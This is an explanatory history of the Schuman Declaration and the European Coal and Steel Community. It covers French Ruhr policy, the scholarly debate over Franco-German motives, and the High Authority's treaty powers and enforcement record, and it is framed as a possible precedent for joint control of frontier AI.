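# Pooling coal and steel to prevent a Franco-German war, and what it implies for joint control of AI

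## What did the Schuman Declaration propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

The Schuman Declaration was a French proposal of 9 May 1950 to place the coal and steel industries of France and West Germany under a single authority. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced it in Paris. It led to the European Coal and Steel Community (the Community), in which France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg ran a common market in coal and steel from 1952 to 2002. The Community was the first of the institutions that grew into the European Union.

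Schuman presented the plan as a way to make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The two countries have not fought since, so the Community is an obvious precedent for anyone who hopes that rival states could share control of a dangerous industry, including frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). How good a precedent it is depends on what Schuman meant and whether he was right.

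### Three wars and two industries

France and Germany had fought three wars in seventy years. Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1870–71 and took Alsace and part of Lorraine. Germany invaded again in 1914, and much of the four-year war that followed was fought on French soil. In 1940 the German army beat France in six weeks and occupied most of the country. Schuman himself was born a German citizen, opened a law firm in Metz when it was German, and entered the French parliament after France recovered the city, according to *From the Schuman Declaration to the birth of the ECSC* (Piodi, 2010), a history for the European Parliament. The Gestapo arrested him during the Second World War, and he escaped in 1942.

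Armies of that period needed steel for guns, shells, ships, tanks and rails. Steelmakers needed coal, which they baked into coke to smelt iron ore. Coal also ran the railways and power stations, so a government planning a long war needed a lot of both. Germany had them together in the Ruhr, a region by the lower Rhine that was home to arms makers such as Krupp, and people on both sides of the border thought of it as Germany's armoury. France had iron ore in Lorraine but too little coal, and before the war it imported more coal than any other country. So the French feared what Germany could make in the Ruhr, but they also wanted some of its coal.

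### French policy on the Ruhr, 1945 to 1950

France first tried to separate the Ruhr from Germany. In September 1945 its foreign minister, Georges Bidault, called the separation of the Rhineland and Westphalia, including the Ruhr, indispensable to European security. Britain opposed this. In a memorandum of June 1946, the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, pointed out that France had already tried something similar in 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations. He thought the occupation had contributed to German inflation and helped the Nazis come to power.

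The French then scaled the demand down. According to *The International Authority for the Ruhr*, from CVCE, a European integration archive at the University of Luxembourg, the foreign ministry wanted international ownership of the German mines and steelworks. From February 1947 France also proposed an international organisation to manage the Ruhr's industries and distribute their output. Britain and the United States, which together occupied the Ruhr, instead set up a German administration to run the mines.

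Meanwhile the occupying powers were limiting German steel directly, and the limit kept rising. In 1946 the four powers agreed on 5.8 million tons a year for all of Germany, which Time put at about a quarter of the prewar level. The Russians had first proposed 3 million and the British 12 million. A year later, as Time's *The Road Back* reported, Britain and the United States allowed 10.7 million tons in their two zones alone. In April 1949 the three western powers set West Germany's limit at 11.1 million tons, which was still the limit when Schuman spoke.

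France wanted a permanent ceiling on German steel production. Wayne Jackson, an American official who had taken part in the talks on the Ruhr, described the French reasoning in an internal note, *Memorandum by Mr. Wayne G. Jackson* (Jackson, 1949). The French wanted a "defense in depth" against German rearmament, with bans on weapons as the outer layer and, behind them, a limit on steel so tight that none would be left over for arms. They also feared that mills left idle by the limit would eventually reopen. Jackson suspected a commercial motive as well, since German steelmakers could probably undersell everyone else, but he doubted that it explained the public support for the policy. The United States said it opposed a permanent ceiling.

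France did get the International Authority for the Ruhr, which six western governments founded in London in April 1949. Its job was to divide the Ruhr's coal, coke and steel between German use and export. It could also order West Germany to change prices, tariffs or transport rates that discriminated against foreign buyers, and it could send investigators to examine records and question witnesses. The voting rules in CVCE's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949) explain why the French were disappointed despite these powers. France, Britain, the United States and Germany had three votes each, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had one each. Most decisions needed eight votes. Until a German government took on its obligations, the occupation authorities cast the German votes, which in practice meant a British officer. Britain and the United States could therefore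 count on nine votes, while France could reach only six even with the support of its three small neighbours.

The Authority also had no say over how much steel Germany made, because the occupying powers set that separately. A different body, the Military Security Board, was responsible for keeping Germany disarmed.

It did not satisfy the Germans either, most of whom saw it as occupation under another name. Konrad Adenauer, who became West Germany's first chancellor in 1949, objected that it covered only his country's industry. He called for extending it to the French, Belgian and Luxembourg coalfields and steel regions, which already went a good part of the way to Schuman's plan.

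By the end of 1949 the French position was weakening. The western foreign ministers met in November, and the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the President* (1949) records their agreed instructions. The Allies would stop dismantling seven large steel plants if West Germany joined the Ruhr Authority. The steel ceiling would stay, and no firm could re-equip its mills without a licence while the industry's capacity exceeded the permitted output. West Germany accepted later that month; German History in Documents and Images' *The Petersberg Agreement* summarises the deal as largely ending the dismantling of heavy industry. This left West Germany with more mills than it could lawfully use, the situation Jackson had heard the French warn against, and a request to use them followed within months.

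### Monnet's draft

Jean Monnet, who had organised wartime supplies and now ran France's national plan for industrial modernisation, developed a proposal to address this problem. He set out the case for it in a note of 3 May 1950, *Discussion paper by Jean Monnet* (Monnet, 1950). West Germany was asking to raise its steel output from 11 to 14 million tonnes, he wrote, and he predicted that France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and France would voice some reservations and then give in.

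Monnet expected German mills to sell abroad at prices France could not match, and French industry to demand protection. Governments would then stop liberalizing trade, the prewar cartels would return, and Germany might turn east for markets and later for political agreements. His note opened with the danger of war, chiefly a war between the western and Soviet blocs, which he thought the cold war was leading to. He judged that nobody could solve the German problem on its existing terms, and that the way out was to change those terms by "determined practical action on one limited but decisive point".

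Piodi dates the proposal to late April. Schuman took it away for the weekend of 29–30 April and came back convinced. He needed a proposal soon because the Allies were about to meet in London to discuss Germany's future and its steel output, and he did not know what position to take. Piodi credits Schuman and his closest advisers with the final wording, but Monnet claimed it for himself in his memoirs.

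Very few people knew of the plan before it was announced. According to Acheson (1950), *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*, the American ambassador to France had learned that Monnet spoke separately with a handful of ministers and that the cabinet approved the plan on the morning of 9 May after a very short discussion. Nobody had consulted the steel industry or told the British. Adenauer did hear in advance and backed the plan at once, although accounts differ on whether he heard over the weekend or only on 8 or 9 May. In his memoirs, excerpted in Spartacus Educational's *Schuman Plan*, he recalled an aide handing him two letters in the cabinet room, one of them a handwritten personal note from Schuman.

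### The text

Schuman said Europe would be built through "concrete achievements which first create a de facto solidarity", rather than all at once or by a single plan. He said the first had to involve France and Germany, because their old opposition stood in the way of everything else.

In the official English version, the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, France proposed to place all French and German coal and steel production "under a common High Authority". This executive would be made up of independent people, appointed in equal numbers by the governments, with a chairman acceptable to all. The plan was supranational, meaning that the High Authority's decisions would bind member states without their consent to each one. This was the sharpest break with the Ruhr Authority, where government delegates voted as their governments instructed and only Germany had to obey.

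Schuman (1950), in *The Schuman Declaration*, an older English translation, gave the High Authority four tasks:

1. to modernise production and improve its quality;
2. to supply coal and steel on identical terms to the French, the German and the other members' markets;
3. to develop exports in common;
4. to level up the living conditions of workers in the two industries.

The declaration proposed ending customs duties on coal and steel between members immediately. A production and investment plan, a scheme for evening out prices and a fund for restructuring would ease the transition, after which production would gradually move to wherever it was most efficient. Étienne Hirsch, Monnet's deputy, told the Americans that this shift might require France to close as much as a fifth of its coal capacity. Monnet's group also admitted to them that it had not thought through the later steps.

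Schuman invited any European country to join. When a British journalist asked how many members the plan needed, he answered that talks would go on even if there were only two. He also called the pool a first step towards a European federation, and near the end of his argument he returned to the point, describing federation as indispensable to peace. A treaty, ratified by the national parliaments, would settle the principles. If the negotiators deadlocked over details, an arbitrator would decide. A representative of the United Nations would report publicly on the pool twice a year.

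The declaration includes two important provisions near its end. The first left ownership of the mines and steelworks unchanged. Schuman proposed joint control, meaning shared power to make binding rules for an industry whoever owns it, whereas French diplomats had asked for international ownership three years earlier. The second left existing restrictions on Germany in place for as long as they remained in force, but added no new ones. The declaration did not cap German steel output, bar either country from turning its steel into weapons, or specify what would happen if a member left.

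### What "materially impossible" could mean

This gap is strange in a plan that claimed to rule out war, and people have filled it in different ways. The phrase can be read in three ways, and one reading can be true while another is false. For example, West Germany might have kept every means of building tanks but lost any reason to use them against France.

On the capability reading, which is the most literal, neither state could arm for war alone because neither would control its own coal and steel. The word "materially" supports this reading, as does Schuman's remark that the pool would change the fate of regions long devoted to making munitions. The pool would also have continued the older French policy of leaving Germany no spare steel. For the pool to work this way, the High Authority would have needed the power to refuse steel to an arms factory, or the two industries would have needed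 to specialise so far that neither country could equip an army without the other.

The rest of the plan aimed at more and cheaper steel for both countries, which fits poorly with the idea that the pool would keep Germany from arming. A senior member of Monnet's own group also seems not to have expected it to. He told the Americans that, if France had to produce more arms, the pool would help it do so efficiently. His personal view was that the plan would end French fear of German aggression, and with it any reason to oppose German rearmament.

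The second reading is based on credible commitment, a promise that others believe because breaking it would hurt the promiser more than keeping it. Given the record, a West German promise never to attack France was hard to believe in 1950. Inside the pool, a government preparing for war would have to divert steel, change investment plans and defy an authority that included the other side's appointees. Others would notice the preparations early, and the offender would lose its place in the common market. Schuman's wording fits this reading. He said the shared production "will make it plain" that war is impossible, which is partly a claim about what each country could see the other doing.

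On the common-interest reading, the pool prevents war by removing the motive for it. Schuman spoke of a "fusion of interest" between France and Germany. If French mills could buy Ruhr coal on the same terms as German mills, France would have less reason to want to hold the Ruhr, and if the Germans were free of controls that applied to them alone, they would have less to resent. The pool could then work even if each state kept the ability to fight. This reading comes closest to Monnet's note, in which he promised French and German industry joint expansion without domination by either. It depends on whether rivalry over coal and steel, or the fear of being dominated through them, had been driving the two countries to war.

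### From declaration to treaty

Six governments began negotiating in June 1950. Britain stayed out because it would not accept the limits on its sovereignty. The Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg delegates, wary of domination by France and Germany, secured a Council of Ministers as a counterweight to the High Authority. The six signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951, in the room of the French foreign ministry where Schuman had made his announcement.

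The old controls lasted about a year after the signing. Two weeks before it, the three occupying powers had renewed the steel ceiling of 11.1 million tons in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement concerning Industrial Controls* (1951), though they now allowed extra steel where it would help the western defence effort. The Ruhr Authority closed in May 1952. The treaty came into force on 23 July 1952, and two days later the same three powers ended their control of German steel capacity in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement Amending the Agreement concerning Industrial Controls* (1952). The High Authority first met that August in Luxembourg, with Monnet as its president. The treaty expired on 23 July 2002, at the end of its fifty-year term.

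## Why did France and West Germany agree to it?

By signing the Treaty of Paris, France and West Germany gave up sole control of two industries that both considered vital to national defence. Many of their industrialists opposed the treaty. Scholars offer four explanations for the decision: France feared a recovered Germany, France needed German coal, both countries feared the Soviet Union, and a few leaders who believed in a united Europe had the power to act on that belief. Most accept that there were several motives but disagree about which mattered most.

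If France and West Germany signed mainly because they shared an enemy, the case is a poor precedent for rivals without one. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued that the Soviet threat was the main reason. In 2012 the journal *International Security* printed four letters by Krotz, Maher and colleagues criticising his view, together with his reply.

### What West Germany gained

West Germany in 1950 was an occupied country with a legal ceiling on its steel production, and the pool promised to remove it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier (2005), in *European Integration as a Solution to War*, think this mattered less to Adenauer than the chance to show neighbouring countries that West Germany wanted peace. They quote him as saying that there was no better way to remove French doubts than to merge coal, iron and steel, the industries on which any rearmament would depend.

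Monnet's forecast supports that ranking. If France was going to give in over the steel ceiling anyway, Adenauer could probably have got it raised by waiting. But waiting would not have got him equal treatment, which he had complained was missing under the Ruhr Authority. David McCourt and Andrew Glencross, two of the letter writers, add that West Germany had to accept such limits to recover full sovereignty and keep some influence over the future of Soviet-controlled East Germany.

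Adenauer went ahead although many German industrialists opposed the plan, and German business did not come to favour such schemes afterwards. In May 1955 the French ambassador in Bonn reported that big business and the economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, opposed further pools on the coal and steel model but favoured a general customs union. Rosato had taken the report as evidence that they opposed the customs union too, a reading Moravcsik (2013) disputes in *Did Power Politics Cause European Integration?*

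### Fear of a recovered Germany

France's motives are more disputed. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, French officials faced the kind of problem that can lead to preventive war, in which a country attacks a rival it expects to be stronger later. In 1945 France was stronger than Germany but did not expect to remain so. It could accept a German promise of good behaviour, hold Germany down, or create an institution that would make the promise believable. The two scholars model this last option formally. France had little reason to trust a promise alone, since Germany had abandoned the peace terms of 1919 once it was strong enough. France tried holding Germany down until 1947, when the Americans demanded more German steel and made Marshall aid for rebuilding Europe conditional on French consent.

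Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier use diaries, private letters and parliamentary records to argue that politicians' concern for peace was sincere, though some historians suspect they talked about peace to sell economic reforms to a sceptical public. Hervé Alphand, a French foreign ministry official, declared in 1947 that limiting Germany's steel potential was the surest guarantee of peace. Schuman had concluded that institutions imposed by the victors would not last, and that without a federal Europe no guarantees against Germany would be enough. In a personal letter to Adenauer, he described French fears of a German attack. Alfred Coste-Floret, who reported on the plan to the French parliament, said it would stop both the German and French states from using heavy industry for war. A Dutch foreign ministry memorandum welcomed the plan because it would let Europe profit from Germany's strength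 without fearing it.

Some of this evidence is better than the rest. Alphand was defending the old policy of steel limits. Coste-Floret wanted votes and Schuman wanted Adenauer's support, so both had reason to stress security whatever their private motives were. The Dutch memorandum is less open to that doubt, but it shows how the plan looked in The Hague rather than why France proposed it. The sources do show that French politicians expected the security argument to persuade people, which would make little sense if few of their listeners had feared Germany.

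In his 2012 reply, Rosato objected that France could have contained Germany without giving up any sovereignty, through a punitive treaty or multinational control of the Ruhr. But France had spent five years asking for similar measures, and the British and Americans had refused most of them.

His better argument concerned the European Defence Community, a plan for a common European army that the six countries signed in 1952. If integration was a good way to contain Germany, the French parliament should have approved the plan, but it voted it down in 1954. Mark Sheetz and Jean-Yves Haine suggested in their letter that the French rejected it because they worried a successful European army would encourage the Americans to go home, leaving France to face a rearmed Germany and the Soviet Union without them. If so, fear of Germany could have led France to accept a coal and steel pool and still reject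 a common army.

### Coal, coke and markets

The economic historian Alan Milward thought France's main motive was to protect its industrial planning. He wrote in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984) that "the Schuman Plan was invented to safeguard the Monnet Plan", the national modernisation programme that Monnet directed.

That programme depended on Ruhr coal and coke. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier note that under it the Allies were to limit German steel production and send France an extra 20 million tons of German coal a year. Once the Americans insisted on German recovery, German mills would use more of that coal themselves. Monnet could no longer hope to keep German industry small, but with equal access to Ruhr coal his programme could continue while German output rose.

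Others have also thought France wanted an economic advantage. Strange (1951), in *The Schumann Plan*, saw the plan's clear aim as shifting economic power in western Europe from Germany to France. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009), a study of French diplomacy in these years, treats the Community as the result of ordinary political bargains, in which France was determined to limit the competitive advantages of German heavy industry.

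Moravcsik argues more broadly that commercial interests have driven European integration, with geopolitics second. But his case studies begin after the Coal and Steel Community was already running, with the talks that led the same six countries to agree in 1957 to form the European Economic Community, a general common market. Even in these later negotiations, he found that geopolitical or ideological motives had an important effect in seven of the fifteen national cases he examined.

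His account of 1955 also suggests that coal and steel were a special case. Adenauer wanted another single-sector pool, such as one for atomic power or transport, but changed his policy within hours when German business leaders threatened to withdraw their support. Adenauer had not let industrialists stop him in 1950, so commercial pressure probably influenced that decision less than the one in 1955.

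Opposition from industry is evidence against any account in which firms drove the plan. It is weaker evidence against Milward's account, because the economic interest he described belonged to state planners, who had not consulted the French steel industry.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier also object to economic explanations. Western European economies depended on one another less in the 1950s than they had around 1900, and governments could have had the gains from trade through a wider free-trade area, as Britain preferred. This is a good point about trade in general, but it applies less well to coal, because abolishing tariffs would not have changed German prices and freight rates that discriminated against foreign buyers.

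### Fear of the Soviet Union

Rosato (2010), in *Europe United*, argues that France and West Germany integrated in order to balance against the Soviet Union and each other. Both were much weaker than the Soviet Union. In his account, small powers facing a much stronger one have reason to set up a central authority, because a loose alliance may waste resources they cannot spare. They dislike giving up sovereignty and will do it only if nothing else offers enough protection. If one of them is much stronger than the rest, it will take charge, but if they are evenly matched, they will share control because none will accept another's.

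In *Europe United*, Rosato combines troop numbers, military spending, steel output and energy to argue that the six founding members had both the motive and the means. He estimates that in 1950 the Soviet Union had about nine times France's military power and three times its economic power. It had three times the military power of the six combined, but a smaller economy. Averaging the two measures gives a Soviet advantage over the six of slightly under two to one. The calculation assumes that West Germany would have made the same military effort as France relative to its population, although it had no armed forces until 1955. American protection gave the six time to combine, and Rosato thinks they did not expect that protection to last.

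These numbers show that the six had a good reason to combine, but not that French ministers acted on it. Rosato accepts that motive, means and opportunity do not prove a cause, and Moravcsik mainly complains that Rosato's book seldom goes further. He also notes that it never mentions Milward's *Reconstruction*. He checked several dozen of Rosato's citations and judged that nearly half seriously misrepresented the source. He chose citations that looked suspicious, so that share does not apply to the whole book, and his most detailed examples concern the common market rather than coal and steel. Moravcsik also had a stake in the dispute, because Rosato had criticised his book.

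The 2012 letters responded to Rosato's *Europe's Troubles* (2011), which argued that the Soviet collapse had removed the strategic reason for keeping the European project going. Ulrich Krotz and Richard Maher answered that the early steps had more to do with Franco-German rivalry. They asked whether Europeans had really meant to balance the Soviet Union with "coal, common market regulations, and cows", and why the smaller states of North and Central America had never integrated to balance the United States. On coal, Rosato reasonably replied that coal and steel were key sources of military power, so they were a sensible place for a balancing coalition to begin.

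He had more trouble with German rearmament. According to Norrin Ripsman's letter, by 1948 French military leaders saw the Soviet Union as the immediate danger and Germany as a medium- or long-term threat, and they thought they needed German troops. But French governments held out until the autumn of 1954, when they had a firm American commitment to stay. The public was even more reluctant. Sheetz and Haine cite an October 1950 poll in which 51 percent of French people opposed German units in a European army and 21 percent favoured them. Ripsman reports that just before the 1954 agreements, two-thirds of those with an opinion feared German rearmament in any form. If the Soviet army had been France's overriding concern, France would probably have wanted German soldiers much sooner.

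Rosato replied that France was unwilling to give up control of its army and preferred NATO, which did not require it to do so. This may explain the 1954 vote, but France had also refused to let West Germany into NATO in 1950. Rosato considered that refusal irrelevant because it did not involve integration. It is still evidence of how much France feared Germany. He conceded that this fear profoundly affected the shape of the Community, since France insisted that the two countries have an equal say, but he denied that it caused the decision to integrate.

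Ripsman suggested a connection between the two fears that fits the record best. The United States wanted German industry restored to contain the Soviet Union. German recovery alarmed France, and Monnet and Schuman responded with the pool. On this account, the Soviet threat mattered mostly through its effect on American policy. This matches Monnet's note of May 1950, which moved from the cold war to German steel. It is also compatible with Milward's account, because German recovery endangered French coal supplies and markets as well as French security.

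### Britain's refusal

Britain faced the same Soviet threat but stayed out of the European institutions until 1973. McCourt and Glencross argued against Rosato that if Britain was still a great power, the coalition against the Soviet Union should have formed around it, and if it was not, it should have joined. Rosato admitted that his article should have dealt with this point. He answered that the six were strong enough without Britain, and that Britain was safer behind the English Channel. It could therefore keep its sovereignty and leave them to counter the Soviet Union, which political scientists call buck-passing.

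Moravcsik read the thirty-five pages in Rosato's book on Britain's decisions about the coal and steel pool and the common army. He found no direct evidence that confidence in the Channel's protection led to either decision.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier's account of British defence thinking does not sound like buck-passing. Bevin, the foreign secretary, regarded control of coal and steel as crucial to national defence. The government assumed that in a war with the Soviet Union, western Europe would soon fall and Britain would be the only European state still fighting beside the Americans. It was therefore hardly relying on its neighbours to hold the Soviet army back, at least in the near future.

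Britain also had economic reasons to stay out. Its steelmakers had far lower costs than continental ones and had recently completed a large investment programme, so they had less to gain from sharing production plans. Of the motives credited to France, Britain most clearly lacked the need for the Ruhr's coal, since it had plenty of its own. Its leaders also still thought of the country as a great power, as Bevin had told the House of Commons in 1947.

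### The convictions of a few leaders

Fear of Germany and concern over coal explain why France needed a new policy in 1950, but they do not fully explain why it chose a supranational authority over a treaty between governments or an agreement between producers. According to Moravcsik's summary, the political scientist Craig Parsons argues in *A Certain Idea of Europe* that leaders' ideas were important when governments negotiated the European treaties, and that economic interests then kept the results in place. His case rests largely on disagreement among the French. Politicians and officials in the same parties and ministries, facing the same Germany, wanted different kinds of Europe, so France's circumstances alone could not have determined the choice. Schuman, who happened to be foreign minister, favoured a supranational Europe.

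Monnet and Schuman prepared the plan in secret, which fits this account, and another foreign minister might have taken a different proposal to the London meeting. But conviction alone was not enough. Monnet also supported the common army, which the French parliament rejected in 1954, and new pools for single industries, which German business blocked the following year. In 1950, by contrast, Schuman needed a proposal within days and had no better one than Monnet's.

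### Peace as motive and peace as result

Even if Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier are right that French leaders designed the Community mainly to prevent another war with Germany, that would not show that it prevented one. Schwok (2018), in *Did European Construction Contribute to Peace?*, observes that the Schuman Declaration presents peace as both the main motive for integration and its main outcome. The letters and debates of 1950 are evidence about the motive, but judging the outcome would require knowing how France and West Germany would have behaved without the Community.

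The pool's effect on peace is harder to judge because states already inclined to peace may be the ones that join. None of the six members was preparing to take another's territory by force. West Germany was disarmed, and its chancellor was looking for ways to reassure France. If these governments would have kept the peace without the pool, the later record would look the same.

French public opinion was less friendly at the start. Ripsman cites surveys in which almost three in four French respondents had a negative opinion of West Germany in 1956. By 1964, 58 percent had a positive opinion and 11 percent a negative one. He credits the change to European institutions, West German democracy and, to a lesser extent, economic integration, but the surveys cannot separate these causes. Governments also made the decision in 1950 without consulting the public. Britain stayed outside the Community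 for its first two decades and did not go to war with France or West Germany in that time either.

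## What could the High Authority control in practice?

The Schuman Declaration described the High Authority in a few sentences, but the treaty that the six governments signed in April 1951 has a hundred articles, many of which limit what the High Authority could do. It could forbid cartels and mergers, police prices and inspect firms' records largely on its own. It had less say over how much firms produced and what they built, and it could do little to a government that defied it.

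The High Authority also owned none of the industry it regulated. As the declaration had promised, Article 83, in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), left "the regime of ownership" of the firms unchanged. The French state kept its nationalised coal mines, and private shareholders kept most of the Ruhr's. The High Authority had no claim on the profits of either, so this was joint control without joint ownership.

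### Members and checks

The High Authority had nine members, who served for six years. Under Articles 9 and 10, the governments chose eight by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. No country could have more than two members, so the French and German members together could never outvote the rest. Members could not take instructions from a government. They could not hold any interest in the coal or steel business while in office or for three years afterwards. The Authority acted by majority vote. It could issue decisions, which were binding in every detail; recommendations, which were binding in their aim but left the recipient to choose the means; and opinions, which were not binding.

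The Council was the strongest check on the High Authority. Each government sent one minister, and the High Authority needed the Council's consent, or "concurrence", for some of its most intrusive measures. Article 28 favoured the big producers. Concurrence took four of the six votes, including at least one from a state that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value, which in practice meant France or West Germany. If the Council split three to three, the High Authority could resubmit its proposal and win if both France and West Germany backed it. The two could therefore block a measure together, but neither could do so without allies.

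The Assembly consisted of 78 delegates from the national parliaments. It could question the High Authority, and under Article 24 it could force all nine of the Authority's members to resign by censuring their annual report with a two-thirds vote. It could not veto a particular decision.

Governments and the Council could ask the Court's seven judges to annul a decision that broke the treaty, exceeded the High Authority's powers or skipped a required procedure. Firms could do so too, mainly against decisions that concerned them individually. But Article 33 normally barred the judges from reviewing the High Authority's reading of the economic facts, so a government that disagreed about whether there was a coal shortage, for example, had to argue its case in the Council.

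### Powers over firms

The table lists the main powers, with the articles they came from and the most a firm could pay for breaking the rules.

| Power | Articles | Council's role | Largest penalty for a firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and inspection | 47, 86 | None | 1% of annual turnover, plus 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay |
| Levy on output | 49, 50 | Consent by two-thirds for a rate above 1% | Surcharge of 5% per quarter of late payment |
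| Investment plans | 54 | None for opinions | The sum improperly spent on the project |
| Prices | 60, 61, 64 | Consultation | Twice the value of the irregular sales, doubled for a repeat offence |
| Quotas in a crisis | 58 | Consent | The value of the excess production |
| Allocation in a shortage | 59 | Could stop it only by unanimity | Twice the value of the goods withheld or diverted |
| Cartels | 65 | None | Twice the turnover in the products concerned, or in serious cases 10% of annual turnover |
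| Mergers | 66 | None in individual cases | 15% of the value of the assets |

The High Authority had real power to inspect firms, because its inspectors had the same rights in each country as that country's own tax officials. Firms paid its levy directly, in effect as a European tax, so it did not depend on governments for its budget. It could also borrow, but only to lend the money on to firms.

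The price rules dealt with an old French complaint that Ruhr mines charged foreigners more than Germans. Firms had to publish their prices and could not charge comparable customers different prices because of their nationality. After consulting the Council, the High Authority could also set maximum prices, or minimum prices in a crisis.

The High Authority's powers over production depended on whether there was too much coal and steel or too little. When demand collapsed, it could declare a "manifest crisis" and give each firm a quota, but only with the Council's consent. In a serious shortage, the Council could agree unanimously on how to divide the supply. If it failed to agree, the High Authority divided the supply among the member states based on their consumption and exports, "independently of the location of production". West Germany therefore had no first claim to Ruhr coal just because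 Germans had mined it. Each government then distributed most of its share at home, which matters for whether the pool could have stopped a country from rearming.

Article 65 voided any agreement between firms to fix prices, restrict output or investment, or divide up markets. The High Authority could permit joint selling if it improved distribution, was no more restrictive than necessary, and did not give the sellers power over prices or control of an appreciable part of the market. Under Article 66, mergers needed its permission in advance, and it could break up illegal ones by forcing a sale of the assets. Americans helped to draft both articles. Governments kept control of most trade policy towards outside countries, and the treaty left wage-setting methods largely alone.

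### One firm and its new mill

Suppose a steelmaker in Lorraine wants to build a rolling mill. Under Article 54 the High Authority can require the firm to submit its plans in advance, and can fine it for supplying false information. The High Authority can then issue an opinion, and must do so if the firm asks for one. It sends the opinion to both the firm and the French government.

If the High Authority thinks Europe already has too many rolling mills, it can advise a firm against building another, but the firm can go ahead anyway. An unfavorable opinion might worry the firm's bankers, but it does not bind them.

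An unfavourable opinion on a planned mill becomes binding only if the High Authority finds that building or running the mill would require subsidies, protection or discrimination that the treaty forbids. Even then, the opinion only bars the firm from using other people's money, so a firm with enough retained profits can still build the mill.

The High Authority has more influence if the firm wants something else from it. It can refuse the firm a loan. If the firm plans to take over a competitor to get the site, it needs permission for the merger. The firm also cannot agree with its rivals on who will build which mill. Once the mill is running, the firm must publish its prices, and a crisis quota could leave some of the mill idle. But if a profitable firm builds a mill with its own money, the High Authority cannot block it on the grounds that the country already has too much steel, or because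 of what the steel is for.

### Powers over governments

Article 4 banned tariffs, quotas and subsidies on coal and steel within the Community. Under Article 88, if a government broke these rules, the High Authority heard its explanation, recorded the violation in a formal decision and set a deadline for correcting it. The government could appeal to the Court. If it lost or did nothing, the High Authority could, with a two-thirds majority in the Council, withhold money it owed the government or let other members depart from the common market rules to offset the harm, for instance by taxing the country's steel. If that failed too, the High Authority could only take the matter back to the Council. It could not fine or expel a member state.

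The High Authority even depended on governments to collect its fines from firms. Article 92 made the fines enforceable through each country's own legal procedures, once a national minister had certified the decision as authentic. A government could not legally refuse on the merits, since only the Court could suspend enforcement, but the High Authority had no officers of its own to collect them.

West Germany's bonus for miners shows how slowly enforcement could work. *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) recounts that the Dutch coal association challenged the bonus in 1956 as an unfair advantage. The Court ruled it illegal in 1961, and West Germany repealed it in 1964, after years of prodding by the High Authority. By then the bonus had lasted at least eight years.

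### Opening the market in 1953

The common market opened on 10 February 1953 for coal, iron ore and scrap, and on 1 May for steel. PACE's *Establisment of the common market for steel* (1953), a report of that May from the Council of Europe's parliamentary archive, says that none of the six countries had been taxing imports of coal, ore or scrap, except for an Italian duty on coke. The caption to CVCE's *Statement made by Jean Monnet* (1953), a film of the opening, is therefore mistaken when it says the first trainload of German coal entered France without paying "the traditional customs duties". Alter and Steinberg call the opening mainly symbolic because there were so few duties to remove.

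That judgment is too harsh for steel, because according to PACE, tariffs and import quotas on steel ended on 1 May and most governments dropped their maximum prices. Trade between France and West Germany had plenty of room to grow. In 1952 other members supplied only 0.2 percent of the finished steel France needed and 6.2 percent of what West Germany needed, compared with 61 percent for the Netherlands.

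Governments soon found other ways to protect their industries. According to Alter and Steinberg, France kept controlling its domestic steel prices in violation of the treaty and gave its steelmakers cheap state-guaranteed loans. West Germany used tax credits, and Italy used tariffs and subsidies that outlasted the five-year transition the other members had granted it. The High Authority removed openly discriminatory rules, including the worst of the railway rates, but some hidden discrimination in rail charges survived.

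The High Authority had trouble with the firms too. In 1954 it admitted that they ignored their published price lists more often than they followed them. It responded by letting them depart from their lists by up to 2.5 percent, a tolerance known as the "Monnet margin". France and Italy challenged the margin, and the Court ruled it illegal. Alter and Steinberg remark that the High Authority was the only body really being held to the rules. They exaggerate a little, given the ruling on the miners' bonus, but here the firms were breaking the rules and the High Authority lost in court.

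### The Ruhr coal cartel

Ruhr mine owners had sold their coal through a joint syndicate since the 1890s, and joint selling was the clearest test of the ban on cartels. The High Authority moved slowly. Under the treaty's transitional rules, it let the owners' postwar sales organisation, GEORG, operate from April 1953 to February 1956, according to an opinion on lagen.nu by an advocate general, who advises the Court before it rules. It then allowed three agencies, Geitling, Präsident and Mausegatt, to sell the coal.

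According to a later opinion on lagen.nu, 38 colliery companies and the three agencies set up a single company in May 1960 to sell nearly all of the Ruhr's coal. The High Authority refused to authorise it, and the agencies went to court. In May 1962, the European Court of Justice upheld the refusal in *Geitling v High Authority*. The court accepted that coal and steel were industries of large units, where competition would always be imperfect. But it also required the High Authority to preserve a necessary minimum of competition, according to a published summary of the ruling, *Geitling Ruhrkohlen-Verkaufsgesellschaft and Others v ECSC High Authority*.

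The High Authority won this case against the most powerful coal owners in Europe without needing a vote in the Council. But the win came nine years after the market opened, and it stopped the owners from forming a single seller without ending joint selling. The three agencies were operating under a provisional permit when the case began.

The High Authority did less about the structure of German industry. Alter and Steinberg note that the Allied effort to break up Germany's concentrated steel firms had weakened by 1952 and was over by 1958.

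### The coal glut of 1959

The treaty's drafters had worried about shortage, but by the late 1950s Europe had too much coal. Oil was cheap, and falling freight costs had made American coal cheap too. Paul Finet, then president of the High Authority, reported that pithead stocks had risen from 7 million tons in 1957 to 22 million in 1958. Belgium, whose mines were old and costly to run, suffered most.

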